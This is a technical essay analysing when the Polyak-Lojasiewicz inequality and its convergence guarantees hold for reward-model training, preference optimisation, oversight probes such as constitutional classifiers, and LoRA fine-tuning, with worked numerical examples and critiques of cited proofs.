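A dataset can also have many comparisons of some pairs and too few of others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) considers three options with true scores 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first two 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The 1,000 comparisons almost certainly give a finite gap between the first two scores. The single comparison sends the gap between the first and third to plus or minus infinity, and with probability 0.27 it goes in the wrong direction. The lowest average loss is about 0.58, but no finite scores attain it. Such a mixture of contested and uncontested comparisons is probably common in preference data. Neither the theorems that assume zero loss nor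 those that assume a finite minimiser apply to it.

All this applies to a model with a free score for each response. A reward model computes its scores from shared features, so a finite solution can exist. For a linear model on fixed features, Sontag shows that one exists exactly when no nonzero direction v satisfies v·x ≥ 0 for every example. This condition also excludes borderline cases, in which v separates some examples and leaves others tied. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* that if features are normally distributed and labels are drawn at random from a logistic model, separable data become exponentially unlikely as the number of examples grows.

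A large network with all its layers trained has far more freedom in how it scores responses than a linear model on fixed features. The closer it comes to being able to give each response any score, the more closely Ford's condition applies to it. The reward model that Revel and colleagues examined had not separated its data by the end of training, although other parameter values might have.

### Contradictory labels and cycles

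If the data aren't separable, the logistic loss can have a finite minimiser, and most of the inequality returns. Sontag works through an example with two training examples and one parameter k. The first has feature 1 and label 0, and the second has feature 2 and label 1. A positive k gives the first example the wrong label, and a negative k does the same to the second. The total loss is

f(k) = log(1 + e^k) + log(1 + e^(−2k))

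Its only critical point is a minimum at k ≈ 0.42, where the loss is about 1.28. The loss grows without limit in both directions, but its slope approaches 1 as k increases and −2 as k decreases. The ratio of half the squared slope to the loss gap is therefore about 1.08 near the minimum but only 0.057 at k = 10 and 0.005 at k = 100. It keeps falling towards zero, so the global inequality fails. The semiglobal version holds because, for any given loss level, the ratio stays above some positive constant wherever the loss is below that level. A run with small steps from k = 0 converges exponentially with μ ≈ 1.08.

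Sontag extends this to linear models of any size whose data meet the condition on v. Freund and colleagues quantify how the convergence rate depends on D, a measure of how far a dataset is from being separable. For each direction v of length 1, they average the amount by which v·x falls below zero over all examples, counting correctly classified examples as zero. D is the smallest of these averages. If D is positive, gradient descent converges exponentially, at a rate that improves after a number of steps proportional to 1/D².

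Their lower bound on the curvature at the minimum contains the factor exp(−0.69X/D), where X is the length of the longest feature vector. In Sontag's example, D is 0.5 and X is 2, so the factor is about 0.06. This makes the bound on the curvature of the average loss 0.039, while the true value is 0.54. With D = 0.05, the factor would be about 10⁻¹². Freund and colleagues call this exponential factor pessimistic and say the curvature in practice is usually close to the bound without it, which is 0.63 in this example.

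The same pattern appears when several annotators judge one pair of responses. If 70% of them prefer the first response, the average loss at score gap z is

0.7 log(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.3 log(1 + e^z)

If 70% of annotators prefer one response, the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap z is σ(z) − 0.7, so the minimum is at z = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, where the loss is 0.61. The curvature there is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is also the PL constant for a run that starts from equal scores. The constant shrinks as agreement rises. If 99 of 100 annotators agree, the minimum is at z ≈ 4.6 and the curvature there is 0.0099. If all of them agree, the loss has no minimum at any finite z, and the constant is zero.

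The choice of step size also matters more when the loss has a finite minimiser. On separable data, gradient descent on a linear model works with any constant step size. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can cycle forever when the data are not separable. With one parameter, a step size of at most one over the curvature at the minimum guarantees convergence from every starting point. For every step size between one and two times this limit, there is a dataset on which some runs cycle forever. With more parameters, cycles can occur even below the limit, although the standard small step sizes still guarantee convergence.

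Preferences can also contradict each other without any pair appearing twice. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model rules out such cycles by assuming transitive preferences, and that real preferences often violate its assumptions. The three score gaps r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A always add up to zero, so their average is zero. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss over the three pairs is at least the loss at a gap of zero, log 2 ≈ 0.69. The cycle meets Ford's condition, so finite scores attain this minimum, but they are equal and don't rank the responses.

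Widening the network doesn't change this, since the bound applies to any way of assigning scores. At the minimum the gradient is zero but the loss is 0.69, so the inequality ½‖∇f‖² ≥ μf is false there. The theorems of Chatterjee and of Barboni and colleagues imply that training reaches zero loss, so they can't apply to a dataset that contains this cycle. The inequality could still hold with f replaced by its gap from 0.69. If the three scores are the variables, the constant μ is then about 0.25 near the minimum.

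A developer can compute the lowest loss that any scores could achieve on a given dataset without training the network. If each response can be given any score, the average loss is a convex function of the scores, so standard methods can find or approach its lowest value. If training ends at a loss of 0.30 and this floor is 0.28, the network's loss is within 0.02 of its own global minimum. If the floor were far below 0.30, the developer could not tell whether training had failed or the network was unable to produce better scores. The check does not help with datasets in which each response appears in only one comparison, because their floor is always zero.

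### Repairs to the loss

A repair can work at two levels. Suppose the loss, as a function of the scores, satisfies the PL inequality with constant μₛ, and the smallest eigenvalue of the scores' tangent kernel is at least λ. Then, as a function of the network's parameters θ, the loss satisfies

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ λ μₛ (f(θ) − f*)

where f* is the lowest loss that any scores could achieve. A better loss function can supply μₛ, but λ depends on the network and the training texts. Averaging over n separate pairs also divides μₛ by n.

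Changing how the loss depends on the scores can't make the inequality hold over the whole parameter space of a typical reward model. Most language models end with a normalisation layer that multiplies each entry of the final vector by a trainable gain. If these gains, any offsets in that layer and the scoring weights w are all zero, every text gets the same score. Changing w alone has no effect because the final vector is zero, and changing the gains, the offsets or any earlier layer has no effect while w is zero. This is therefore a critical point for any loss computed from the score gaps, even with skip connections, and it is the same kind of saddle as in the two-layer network.

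| Repair | In the scores | In the network's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding the scores or parameters | Yes, in a version for constrained problems | No, because bad critical points can lie within the bounds |
| Weight decay | Does not act on the scores directly | Globally for linear models on fixed features; at best locally for deep networks |
| Soft labels | Semiglobal version | Only where the tangent kernel stays positive |
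| Squared loss on score gaps | Global version | Only where the tangent kernel stays positive |
| Penalty on score size | Global version | Only where the tangent kernel stays positive |

If no score gap can exceed 5, the curvature of the logistic loss in the gap is at least 0.0066. With a limit of 10, this falls to 0.000045. Bong and Rinaldo explain that earlier theorists used such limits to make the loss strongly convex and guarantee a solution, but Bong and Rinaldo consider it unrealistic to know a suitable limit in advance. For a pair whose labels all agree, the loss is lowest at the limit, where its slope isn't zero. Gradient descent therefore has to move the scores back inside the limit after each step, and the inequality has to use these corrected steps instead of the gradient. A proof can't simply assume that the parameters stay bounded without enforcing it, because gradient descent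 makes them grow without bound on separable data.

**Weight decay** adds a penalty (α/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. For a linear model on fixed features, the penalized loss is strongly convex, so it satisfies the inequality globally with μ = α. With α = 0.01 and a single pair whose feature difference is 1, the score gap that minimizes this loss is about 3.4 instead of infinity.

For a network whose score gap is the product ab of two weights, the penalised loss is

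log(1 + e^(−ab)) + (α/2)(a² + b²)

With a penalty of α = 0.01, the loss has two separate minimisers, at a = b = 2.14 and a = b = −2.14, where its value is 0.056. It still has a saddle at zero, where its value is 0.69, so the inequality fails globally. Near the minimisers it holds locally, with a constant of about 0.02. A penalty of α ≥ ½ would remove the saddle, but only by making a = b = 0 the minimiser, where the model can't rank anything.

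A developer can use soft labels, which replace certainty with, for example, a 90% preference for the chosen response. The best gap for each pair is then log 9 ≈ 2.2, and the curvature there is 0.09. Soft labels in effect give each response in a pair a fraction of the wins, so a finite solution exists even if the dataset compares each response only once. The slope of the loss stays bounded at large gaps, so only the semiglobal version of the inequality holds.

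Ghosh and colleagues show that if the soft labels equal the true preference probabilities, the loss for a linear model with no redundant features and more examples than features has its unique minimum at the true parameters. Sampled hard labels move the minimum elsewhere. Developers don't know the true probabilities, so Zhu and colleagues update the labels with the model's own predictions after each pass through the data. They report better reward models than with fixed hard labels. But each update changes the loss function, so the PL inequality for one set of labels doesn't guarantee convergence for the whole run.

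If the target for each score gap is 1, the squared loss ½(r₁ − r₂ − 1)² satisfies the global inequality in the gap with μ = 1. The theorems for squared error then apply again, under the same conditions on width or starting loss. However, training pushes a gap of 5 back towards 1, even when the preferred response deserves the larger gap. A preference cycle still prevents zero loss, since its lowest possible average loss is ½. The developer also has to apply the squared error to the scores rather than the predicted probabilities, because the squared error of a probability flattens out as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

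Faster convergence doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Taheri and Thrampoulidis used squared error to train a linear model with far more parameters than examples. The training loss fell exponentially, as the PL inequality implies, but the loss on new data was lowest after about 50 steps and then rose sharply.

**A penalty on score size** adds (α/2)(r₁² + r₂²) to the logistic loss of each pair, which makes the loss strongly convex in the two scores, with μₛ = α. With α = 0.01, the best gap for a unanimous pair is about 3.9. The penalty also determines the constant c in the scores. Unlike squared error with a fixed target, it still allows larger gaps where annotators agree than where they disagree. Of the five repairs, it changes the Bradley-Terry loss least while making it globally PL in the scores, although a small α also means a small PL constant. The network's tangent kernel still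 has to stay positive throughout training.

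## How do papers on preference learning justify their convergence guarantees?

Several papers on learning from preferences derive fast convergence from the PL inequality. Some prove the inequality for simple models, while others assume it for whole language models. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the case of reward models, because it states the inequality for the Bradley-Terry loss itself. Its proof contains an error. The proof can be repaired using convexity, but only because the paper's reward model is linear, and the resulting convergence rate depends on the data differently.

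### Linear reward models with bounded weights

Nika and colleagues give each response the score ω·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a fixed feature vector of length at most 1 and training adjusts only the weights ω. If a gradient step takes ω outside a ball of radius F around zero, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point of the ball. This keeps the difference between any two responses' scores between −2F and 2F, away from the flat tail of the logistic loss.

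Let d be the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let ξ be the smallest squared length of d among the n training pairs. The PL constant that Nika and colleagues state simplifies to

μ = ξ e^(−4F) / (n (1 + e^(2F)))

For large F this is about ξ e^(−6F)/n, so adding 1 to F divides the constant by about 400.

Their main theorem leaves out such factors and gives the convergence rate as (1 − 1/n)ᵗ after t steps. For 82,000 pairs, that would halve the error about every 57,000 steps. With the full constants, the guarantee halves the error only every 11 trillion steps for a reward model that can express a 99% preference. Such a model needs a score gap of 4.6, which requires F to be at least 2.3. Setting F = 2.3 and ξ = 1 makes μ about 10⁻¹¹ and the smoothness constant in the proof, 2e^(2F), about 200.

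The paper has a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score of a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability at the start of training. Nika and colleagues assume a log-linear language model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for fixed features ψ. The DPO loss then becomes logistic regression with an offset for each pair. Its PL constant shrinks roughly as e^(−10β(B + J)), where B bounds the length of θ and J bounds the offsets.

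### One pair with both labels

The gradient of the average loss is an average of n vectors, one for each pair, and the proof needs a lower bound on its length. In the DPO proof, Nika and colleagues bound the squared length of the sum from below by the sum of the squared lengths, on the grounds that every quantity involved is non-negative. The proof for reward models takes the same step without explaining it. But for two vectors u and v,

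‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v

and the last term is negative when they point in opposing directions.

Suppose two annotators judge the same pair of responses and disagree. With a single feature, the two values of d are 1 and −1, and the average loss is

½ log(1 + e^(−ω)) + ½ log(1 + e^ω)

At ω = 0, the two examples contribute slopes of −½ and ½, which cancel, so the squared gradient is zero. But the step in the proof implies that it is at least 1/8. This lower bound is positive everywhere in the ball, so it fails whenever the minimum lies inside the ball, because the gradient is zero at that minimum.

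In this example the PL inequality itself still holds. For F = 1, the curvature of the loss is at least 0.197 throughout the ball, so the loss is strongly convex and satisfies the inequality with μ = 0.197, well above the stated constant of 0.0011.

A small change to the example makes the stated constant wrong too. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in one pair and the shorter one in another, while a second feature is slightly higher for the preferred response in both. The values of d are (1, 0.0001) and (−1, 0.0001). At ω = 0 the length terms cancel, leaving a gradient with norm 0.00005. With F = 1, the best weights in the ball are (0, 1), and they lower the loss by about 0.00005 from its value at zero. Half the squared gradient norm divided by this gap is 0.000025, about 40 times smaller than the stated μ of 0.0011.

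The loss also falls more slowly than the theorem guarantees. With the step size from the proof, the theorem's constants imply that at most 33% of the initial loss gap remains after 15,000 steps. About 95% actually remains, because the second weight has moved only from 0 to 0.05.

### What convexity rescues

For a linear reward model, the loss is convex, and this is enough to restore exponential convergence. Inside the ball, no score gap exceeds 2F in size, so the curvature of the logistic loss in each gap is at least

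κ = 1 / (2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F))

Let Σ be the average of the matrices ddᵀ over the training pairs, and λ its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The loss is strongly convex with constant κλ along every direction in the span of the feature differences. If training starts at ω = 0, ω stays in that span, because the gradient lies in it and projecting back onto the ball only rescales ω. By standard theory, training then converges exponentially with a factor of 1 − κλ per step, for a step size of 1. Nika and colleagues use a similar curvature bound later in their proof to show that a small loss gap implies a small error in the weights.

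This argument also avoids a problem at the edge of the ball, where the best weights lie if the data are separable. The ordinary PL inequality isn't enough there for projected gradient descent, although Nika and colleagues treat it as sufficient.

The repaired rate depends less heavily on F, since κ shrinks only as e^(−2F). But λ takes the place of ξ/n, and the two can differ greatly in either direction:

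| Feature differences | λ | ξ/n |
|---|---|---|
| n vectors of length 1, all at right angles | 1/n | 1/n |
| One pair that 1,000 annotators judge, with d equal to 1 or −1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| (1, 0.0001) and (−1, 0.0001) | 0.00000001 | 0.5 |

The nonzero eigenvalues of Σ are those of the tangent kernel of the score gaps, divided by n, so the repair depends on the same quantity as the theorems on neural networks. But it doesn't extend to those networks, because the loss is no longer convex in the parameters once training adjusts the layers that produce φ.

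Omitted constants also matter in the next stage, where a developer trains a language model against the finished reward model. Nika and colleagues summarise the error there as falling like e^(−t)/β. The detailed theorem has e^(−C(t − 1)), where, for Y possible responses,

C = (1/Y) exp(−1/β − 4(B + 1/β)√Y)

Even with two possible responses and β = B = 1, C is about 0.000002. Reducing the error bound by a factor of e then takes about 450,000 steps instead of one.

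### Assuming the inequality for a whole network

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) train a language model in rounds so that its responses win as many comparisons as possible. In each round, the model writes pairs of responses and a judge picks the winners. The algorithm computes a target for each response's logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. The target combines the logit from the previous round, the logit from the original model and the result of the comparison. The model then fits these targets with squared error, which does not have the flat tail of the logistic loss.

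Yang and colleagues assume that the PL inequality holds in every round, at every parameter setting in a closed, bounded region, with the same constant μ. They assume this for both the loss on the M sampled comparisons and the expected loss over all prompts and responses. In support, they cite three papers that they say prove the condition for overparameterised networks, including transformers.

Two of these contain the theorems of Liu, Zhu and Belkin and of Yongtao Wu and colleagues, which require random starting weights and very wide layers. A language model in its second round of preference training meets neither condition. The third, which shares authors with *Faster WIND*, is about in-context learning, where a transformer learns a task from examples in its prompt.

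The assumption also covers more parameter settings than local theorems can. If these settings include the point where the output weights and the final normalisation layer's parameters are all zero, the inequality fails there, as it does for a reward model.

The usual kernel argument can't prove the inequality for the expected loss, because there are far more possible responses than any model has parameters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The inequality can also be false for an expected loss, as it is for Safran and colleagues' small ReLU network.

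Yang and colleagues verify the assumption only for logits that are linear in fixed features. Their condition requires the matrix of average feature products to have full rank, so the sample must contain at least as many responses as features. This is the opposite of the overparameterised case they cite in support.

The inequality also plays an unexpected part in their theorem. The algorithm takes the exact minimiser of the sampled loss in each round as given, so the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. Instead, μ controls how well a minimiser on M samples does on the expected loss. The resulting error is proportional to

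√(log M / (μM))

when μ is small. If μ is 100 times smaller, the same accuracy takes roughly 100 times as many samples.

Another constant makes the bound very loose. The required number of samples is proportional to a factor containing exp((2/β)((1 + βη)L₀/η + 1)). Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, η is the size of each round's update, and L₀ is the most that any logit can differ between two parameter settings. With β = η = 0.1 and L₀ = 1, the exponential is about 10⁹⁶.

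The method works well in practice. Yang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, rose from 7.99 after the first round to 8.20 after the third. They didn't estimate μ or test whether each round reached its minimum, so the result provides little evidence about whether the assumption holds.

### A penalty and a bounded region

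Changing the objective can make the inequality easier to prove. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses SAIL, a method for keeping preference training effective as the distribution of data shifts. SAIL reduces a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains another, to a single level. Wu and colleagues explain that the resulting objective isn't guaranteed to be strongly concave, the counterpart of strong convexity for maximisation. They add a penalty on the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that the new objective satisfies the PL inequality within a bounded parameter space, and derive global convergence from it.

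A simple example shows why such a result may need a bounded region. Suppose a model chooses between two responses and annotators always prefer the first. Let z be the difference between the two logits, so that the model picks the first response with probability σ(z). The original model picks each with probability ½. Adding the KL divergence of the new model from the original one to the logistic loss gives

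log(1 + e^(−z)) + KL

The only critical point is a minimum at z ≈ 1.28, where the total is 0.41. But the KL divergence can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the penalty flattens out as z grows. At z = 10, the total is 0.69 and its slope is 0.0004, so half the squared slope divided by the gap to the minimum is about 0.0000003. The inequality holds on every bounded interval, but its constant shrinks rapidly as the interval widens, and no positive constant works for all z.

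The penalty also changes which solution training finds. At the minimum in this example, the model picks the preferred response only 78% of the time, although the annotators are unanimous. A convergence guarantee for a penalised objective means that training reaches such a compromise between matching the annotators' choices and keeping the penalty small.

### An inequality with an error term

No reward model can represent preference cycles, so they require a different objective. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a language model that no other model can beat more than half the time. For a cycle of three responses, choosing each one a third of the time achieves this. A penalty of strength β on the KL divergence from the original model keeps the trained model close to it. The shortfall S(θ) measures how much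 the best opponent could gain against the model with parameters θ, and the goal of training is to reduce it to zero.

The objective isn't convex in the parameters of the model. Tiapkin and colleagues say that they can't guarantee global convergence without further assumptions, and adopt an approximate PL inequality:

‖∇J(θ)‖² + ε ≥ 2m S(θ)

J is the model's penalised loss against a fixed copy of itself, m corresponds to μ, and ε accounts for the limits of what the model can represent. At a critical point, this gives S(θ) ≤ ε/(2m) instead of S(θ) = 0, so a critical point can be far from optimal if m is tiny, even when ε is small.

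The inequality holds with ε = 0 for a softmax table, which has one adjustable number for each response and no prompts. The constant is m = β e^(−2/β) c², where c depends on the original model. Even in this case, the inequality isn't enough for convergence, because the model is trained against itself and every update also changes its opponent. The theorem for the basic method therefore requires βm ≥ 1 for the table. Since c is at most 1, this is possible only if β is at least 1.76.

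Such a strong penalty barely allows the model to change. A win probability lies between 0 and 1, so the solution can change the relative odds of two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β).

| Penalty β | Largest possible βm | Largest change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 7.4 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00000000002 | 22,000 times |

Among these rows, only β = 2 can meet the condition, and at that value training can't even double the odds of a better response. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether the condition is necessary or a by-product of their proof. On a synthetic problem, they found that the shortfall sometimes rose during training for several existing methods, including Online IPO, which is equivalent to their basic method.

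Their solution is to train in rounds and add a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. The total penalty in each round is then strong enough for the theorem to apply, even if β is small. For β = 0.1, the total penalty reaches 1.76 only if the rounds are short, and the bound on the distance to the solution then falls by about 3% per round. Halving the bound takes at least 23 rounds, each a separate training run.

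Tiapkin and colleagues extend the result to models with a non-degenerate Fisher information matrix. This term usually means that every small change to the parameters changes the response probabilities at a rate that stays above some positive bound. Their experiment on Gemma-3-4B doesn't meet this condition because it trained low-rank adapters, which add a product of two small matrices to a weight matrix. Enlarging one matrix by 1% and shrinking the other to match changes the parameters but leaves the product, and therefore the model, unchanged.

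The practical version also replaces the separate rounds with a moving average of the weights. It won 53% of comparisons against Online DPO and 56% against Online IPO, with a larger Gemma model as the judge. These results support the second penalty as a design choice, but they are not evidence that the PL inequality holds for the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Keeping the optimisation gap in the theorem

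A theorem about preference learning can also avoid assuming the PL inequality. Sun, Shen and Ton allow for a remaining gap in the training loss, so their theorem applies to any algorithm that gets within this gap, whatever the shape of the loss. Applying the theorem to a particular training run requires showing that the run got close enough.

Nika and colleagues also bound the two sources of error separately. The error from limited data is of the order of √(D/n), where D is the number of features and n is the number of preference pairs, and the error from incomplete training is of the order of (1 − 1/n)ᵗ after t steps. For 82,000 pairs and 4,096 features, the first is about 0.22 if we ignore constants. The second takes about 123,000 steps to fall to the same level. After 320 steps, the length of NVIDIA's training run, it would still be 0.996. These are upper bounds for plain gradient descent,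 so they don't show whether NVIDIA's reward model was well or poorly trained.

The theorem of Sun and colleagues requires more precise training on larger datasets. If the PL inequality held, halving the permitted optimality gap would add only a fixed number of steps. But with the ordinary logistic loss on separable data, halving the gap roughly doubles the length of training.

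## Do linear probes and low-rank fine-tuning have a firmer guarantee?

A linear probe with weight decay satisfies the PL inequality at every parameter setting, and the developer sets the inequality's constant by choosing the strength of the weight decay. The proof needs no assumption about width, starting weights or the tangent kernel. But the oversight systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe combine probes with language models, and the theorems on fine-tuning language models are much weaker.

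### A probe with weight decay

Let x be the activation vector of a training example, with one extra entry that is the same for every example, so that the probe's constant counts as one of its weights w. With s = +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless examples, the loss is

f(w) = average of log(1 + exp(−s w·x)) + (α/2)‖w‖²

The average is convex because each term is a convex function of a score that is linear in w. The penalty has curvature α in every direction, so f is strongly convex and satisfies the inequality with μ = α. The logistic loss has curvature of at most ¼ in the score, so L is at most ¼ + α if no x is longer than 1.

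With α = 0.01, μ is 0.01 and L is at most 0.26. Each step of size 1/0.26 then multiplies the loss gap by at most 0.96, so about 350 steps are enough to shrink it a millionfold. This holds from any starting point, even if the labels contradict each other or the data are separable.

A known constant also gives the developer a stopping test. Rearranging the inequality gives

f(w) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖² / (2μ)

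so once the gradient's length falls to 0.001, the loss is within 0.00005 of the global minimum. Developers can't run this test on a large network, because they don't know μ.

The number of steps depends on the scale of the activations. If their length can reach 100, L rises to about 2,500 and the bound rises to about 3.5 million steps. Dividing the activations by 100 brings the bound back to 350 steps, but the weights must then be 100 times as large to produce the same scores, so the penalty has a stronger effect.

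Suppose the data are one harmful example with a single activation of 0.1 and one harmless example with −0.1. Any positive weight classifies both correctly. With α = 0.01, the best weight is only about 4, which gives the harmful example a probability of 0.60. With α = 0.0001, the probability rises to 0.97, but the number of steps needed to guarantee a millionfold reduction grows to about 35,000.

With this kind of penalty, the classical number of steps is proportional to the condition number L/μ, ignoring logarithmic factors. In *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) proved that for separable data, a large constant step size reduces this number to one proportional to the square root of L/μ, although the loss no longer falls at every step. For α = 0.0001, L/μ is about 2,500 and its square root is about 50.

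### A probe without weight decay

Without the penalty, the guarantee fails on separable data, where small steps reduce the loss only in proportion to 1/t. Probes that read many layers are likely to face this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 4,096 activations in each. It has about 188,000 weights. If each training example supplies one activation vector and there are fewer examples than weights, the vectors can be linearly independent, and when they are, the data are separable.

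Large steps help here too. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that on separable data, a step size of 1/ε brings the loss down to ε in a number of steps of the order of

(ln(1/ε))ᵖ

where p depends only on the margin and the rank of the data. The earlier bound was of the order of 1/√ε. For ε = 0.000001, the earlier bound is about 1,000 steps if we ignore constants and logarithms. The new one is about 190 steps if p = 2, but about 500,000 if p = 5, so for some datasets it improves on the old bound only at much lower losses. The PL inequality still fails for this loss, since the speed comes from the step size.

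### The best linear classifier may be a poor one

Training a linear probe with weight decay is guaranteed to find the linear classifier with the lowest penalised loss on the chosen activations, but that classifier may still be unable to detect harmful prompts. Suppose two activations can each be 0 or 1, and a prompt is harmful when exactly one of them is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the probe at the global minimum gives every prompt a probability of ½, so it can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

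In tests on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error of 6.2% for a linear probe that averages over the prompt, against 2.6% for the non-linear probe they selected. Their measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, so the limits of a linear score don't fully explain the result. Another linear probe, trained the same way but using a moving average of the token scores at test time, had an error of 8.6%. The convergence guarantee covers only training, so it doesn't apply to the choice of how to average scores at test time.

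For a linear probe with weight decay, the guarantee would make their 100 random starts unnecessary, because a strongly convex loss has only one minimiser. One complete run would be enough if it used plain gradient descent or a standard logistic regression solver. They used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradient step, so it doesn't necessarily settle at the minimiser of the penalised loss.

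### How developers build oversight classifiers

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared designs that need little compute at Anthropic, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. Its simplest probe has the same form and training loss as the linear probe for Gemini. Another probe appends a fixed question about whether the prompt is harmful and reads the activations at the end of that question. Both are linear in their trained weights, so both would have the global guarantee with weight decay, but the training objective the paper gives doesn't include weight decay.

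They also retrained only the last layer of the language model to answer "harmful" or "not". This layer multiplies trained matrices, so its loss isn't convex and training isn't guaranteed to reach a global minimum. It still outperformed the probes. It did about as well as a separate classifier that takes 25% as much compute to run as the main model, while the better probes were comparable to one that takes about 2%.

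Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the two-stage design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its linear probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the fine-tuned language model. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the language model's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% when the system protects Claude Opus 4.0.

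This probe is linear, but its loss is non-convex because the token weights depend on the scores. A softmax sets these weights, so the loss concentrates on the tokens that the probe already scores as most harmful. Suppose a harmful exchange has two tokens, and the probe reads a single activation that is 1 on one token and −0.5 on the other. If the probe's parameter is w, the scores are w and −0.5w. With weight decay of 0.01 and no smoothing of the scores, the loss has a global minimum of about 0.10 near w = 3.6. It also has a local minimum of about 0.21 near w = −4.8, and gradient descent with small steps from w = −1 converges to it. If the two tokens had equal weights, the loss would be strongly convex.

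Anthropic used the softmax weighting because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin the same way as a harmless one. Plain cross-entropy would push the probe towards a probability of ½ throughout the shared beginning. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who deliberately look for failures, the weighting improved the probe. Averaging the scores over 16 tokens, which preserves convexity, also helped. The combination worked best, so Anthropic gave up the guarantee of a global minimum for a more robust probe.

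The probe Google DeepMind selected passes each token's activations through a small network and then an attention mechanism. In a two-stage design, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is prompted for the task but not trained for it.

| Component | What training adjusts | PL inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain cross-entropy, weight decay | One weight per activation | Global, with μ = α |
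| The same probe without weight decay | One weight per activation | Semiglobal at best; fails on separable data |
| Linear probe with score-dependent token weights | One weight per activation | No general guarantee |
| Attention probe | A small network on frozen activations | Local at best |
| Language model with one or more layers retrained | Some or all of the model's weights | Local at best |
| Prompted language model | Nothing | No training loss |

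A guarantee for one component doesn't extend to the whole system. Each component minimises its own loss, but the system's errors depend on the thresholds and on whether the components make the same mistakes.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and its saddle

Developers can fine-tune a reward model or an oversight classifier with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, this means training 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Training usually starts with B at zero and A random, so BA is zero and the model is unchanged at first.

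The product BA creates the same saddle as the two-layer network with loss ½(ab − 1)². Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, point out that the gradient is zero at A = B = 0 whatever the original loss. If some low-rank update can lower the pretrained model's loss, that point is not a global minimum, so the global PL inequality fails even if the loss is strongly convex in W.

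Mu and Klabjan proved that the smallest squared gradient over T steps falls at least as fast as 1/log T, up to a constant. Wang, Liu and Lui (2026) tightened the analysis in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation*. Ignoring constants, the old bound guarantees a gradient shorter than 0.1 within about e¹⁰⁰ steps, and the new one within about 10,000. But gradients are also small near a saddle point, so neither result establishes that training reaches a global minimum. Wang and colleagues also constructed an example with noisy gradients in which the expected loss is infinite after every step, whatever rule sets the step size. Momentum and fixed-length steps avoid this problem.

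Some papers prove exponential convergence by assuming the PL inequality for the loss as a function of the full weights. *Randomized Asymmetric Chain of LoRA* (2024) and *Bernoulli-LoRA* (2025) do this for LoRA variants that train one of the two matrices while the other stays fixed at random values. If the fixed matrix picks out 8 random directions from 4,096, it captures on average 1/512 of the squared gradient, and the guaranteed rate shrinks accordingly. *SDS-LoRA* (2026) assumes the inequality only near the pretrained weights, and calls the condition restrictive for deep learning in general but plausible for fine-tuning. None of the three papers establishes whether the full network satisfies it.

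### When LoRA has no bad local minima

Another approach is to rule out bad local minima without proving the PL inequality. In *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) replace the model with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights, as in the theory of very wide networks. The loss can be any non-negative, twice-differentiable convex function of the outputs, including cross-entropy. They assume that full fine-tuning has a global minimiser, which weight decay ensures.

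For N examples with K outputs each, the theorem requires a rank r such that

r(r + 1)/2 > KN

If the developer adds a tiny random quadratic term to the loss, then with probability 1 every point with zero gradient and no downward curvature is a global minimiser. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely doesn't converge to a saddle with downward curvature, so if it converges, it almost surely reaches a global minimum. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

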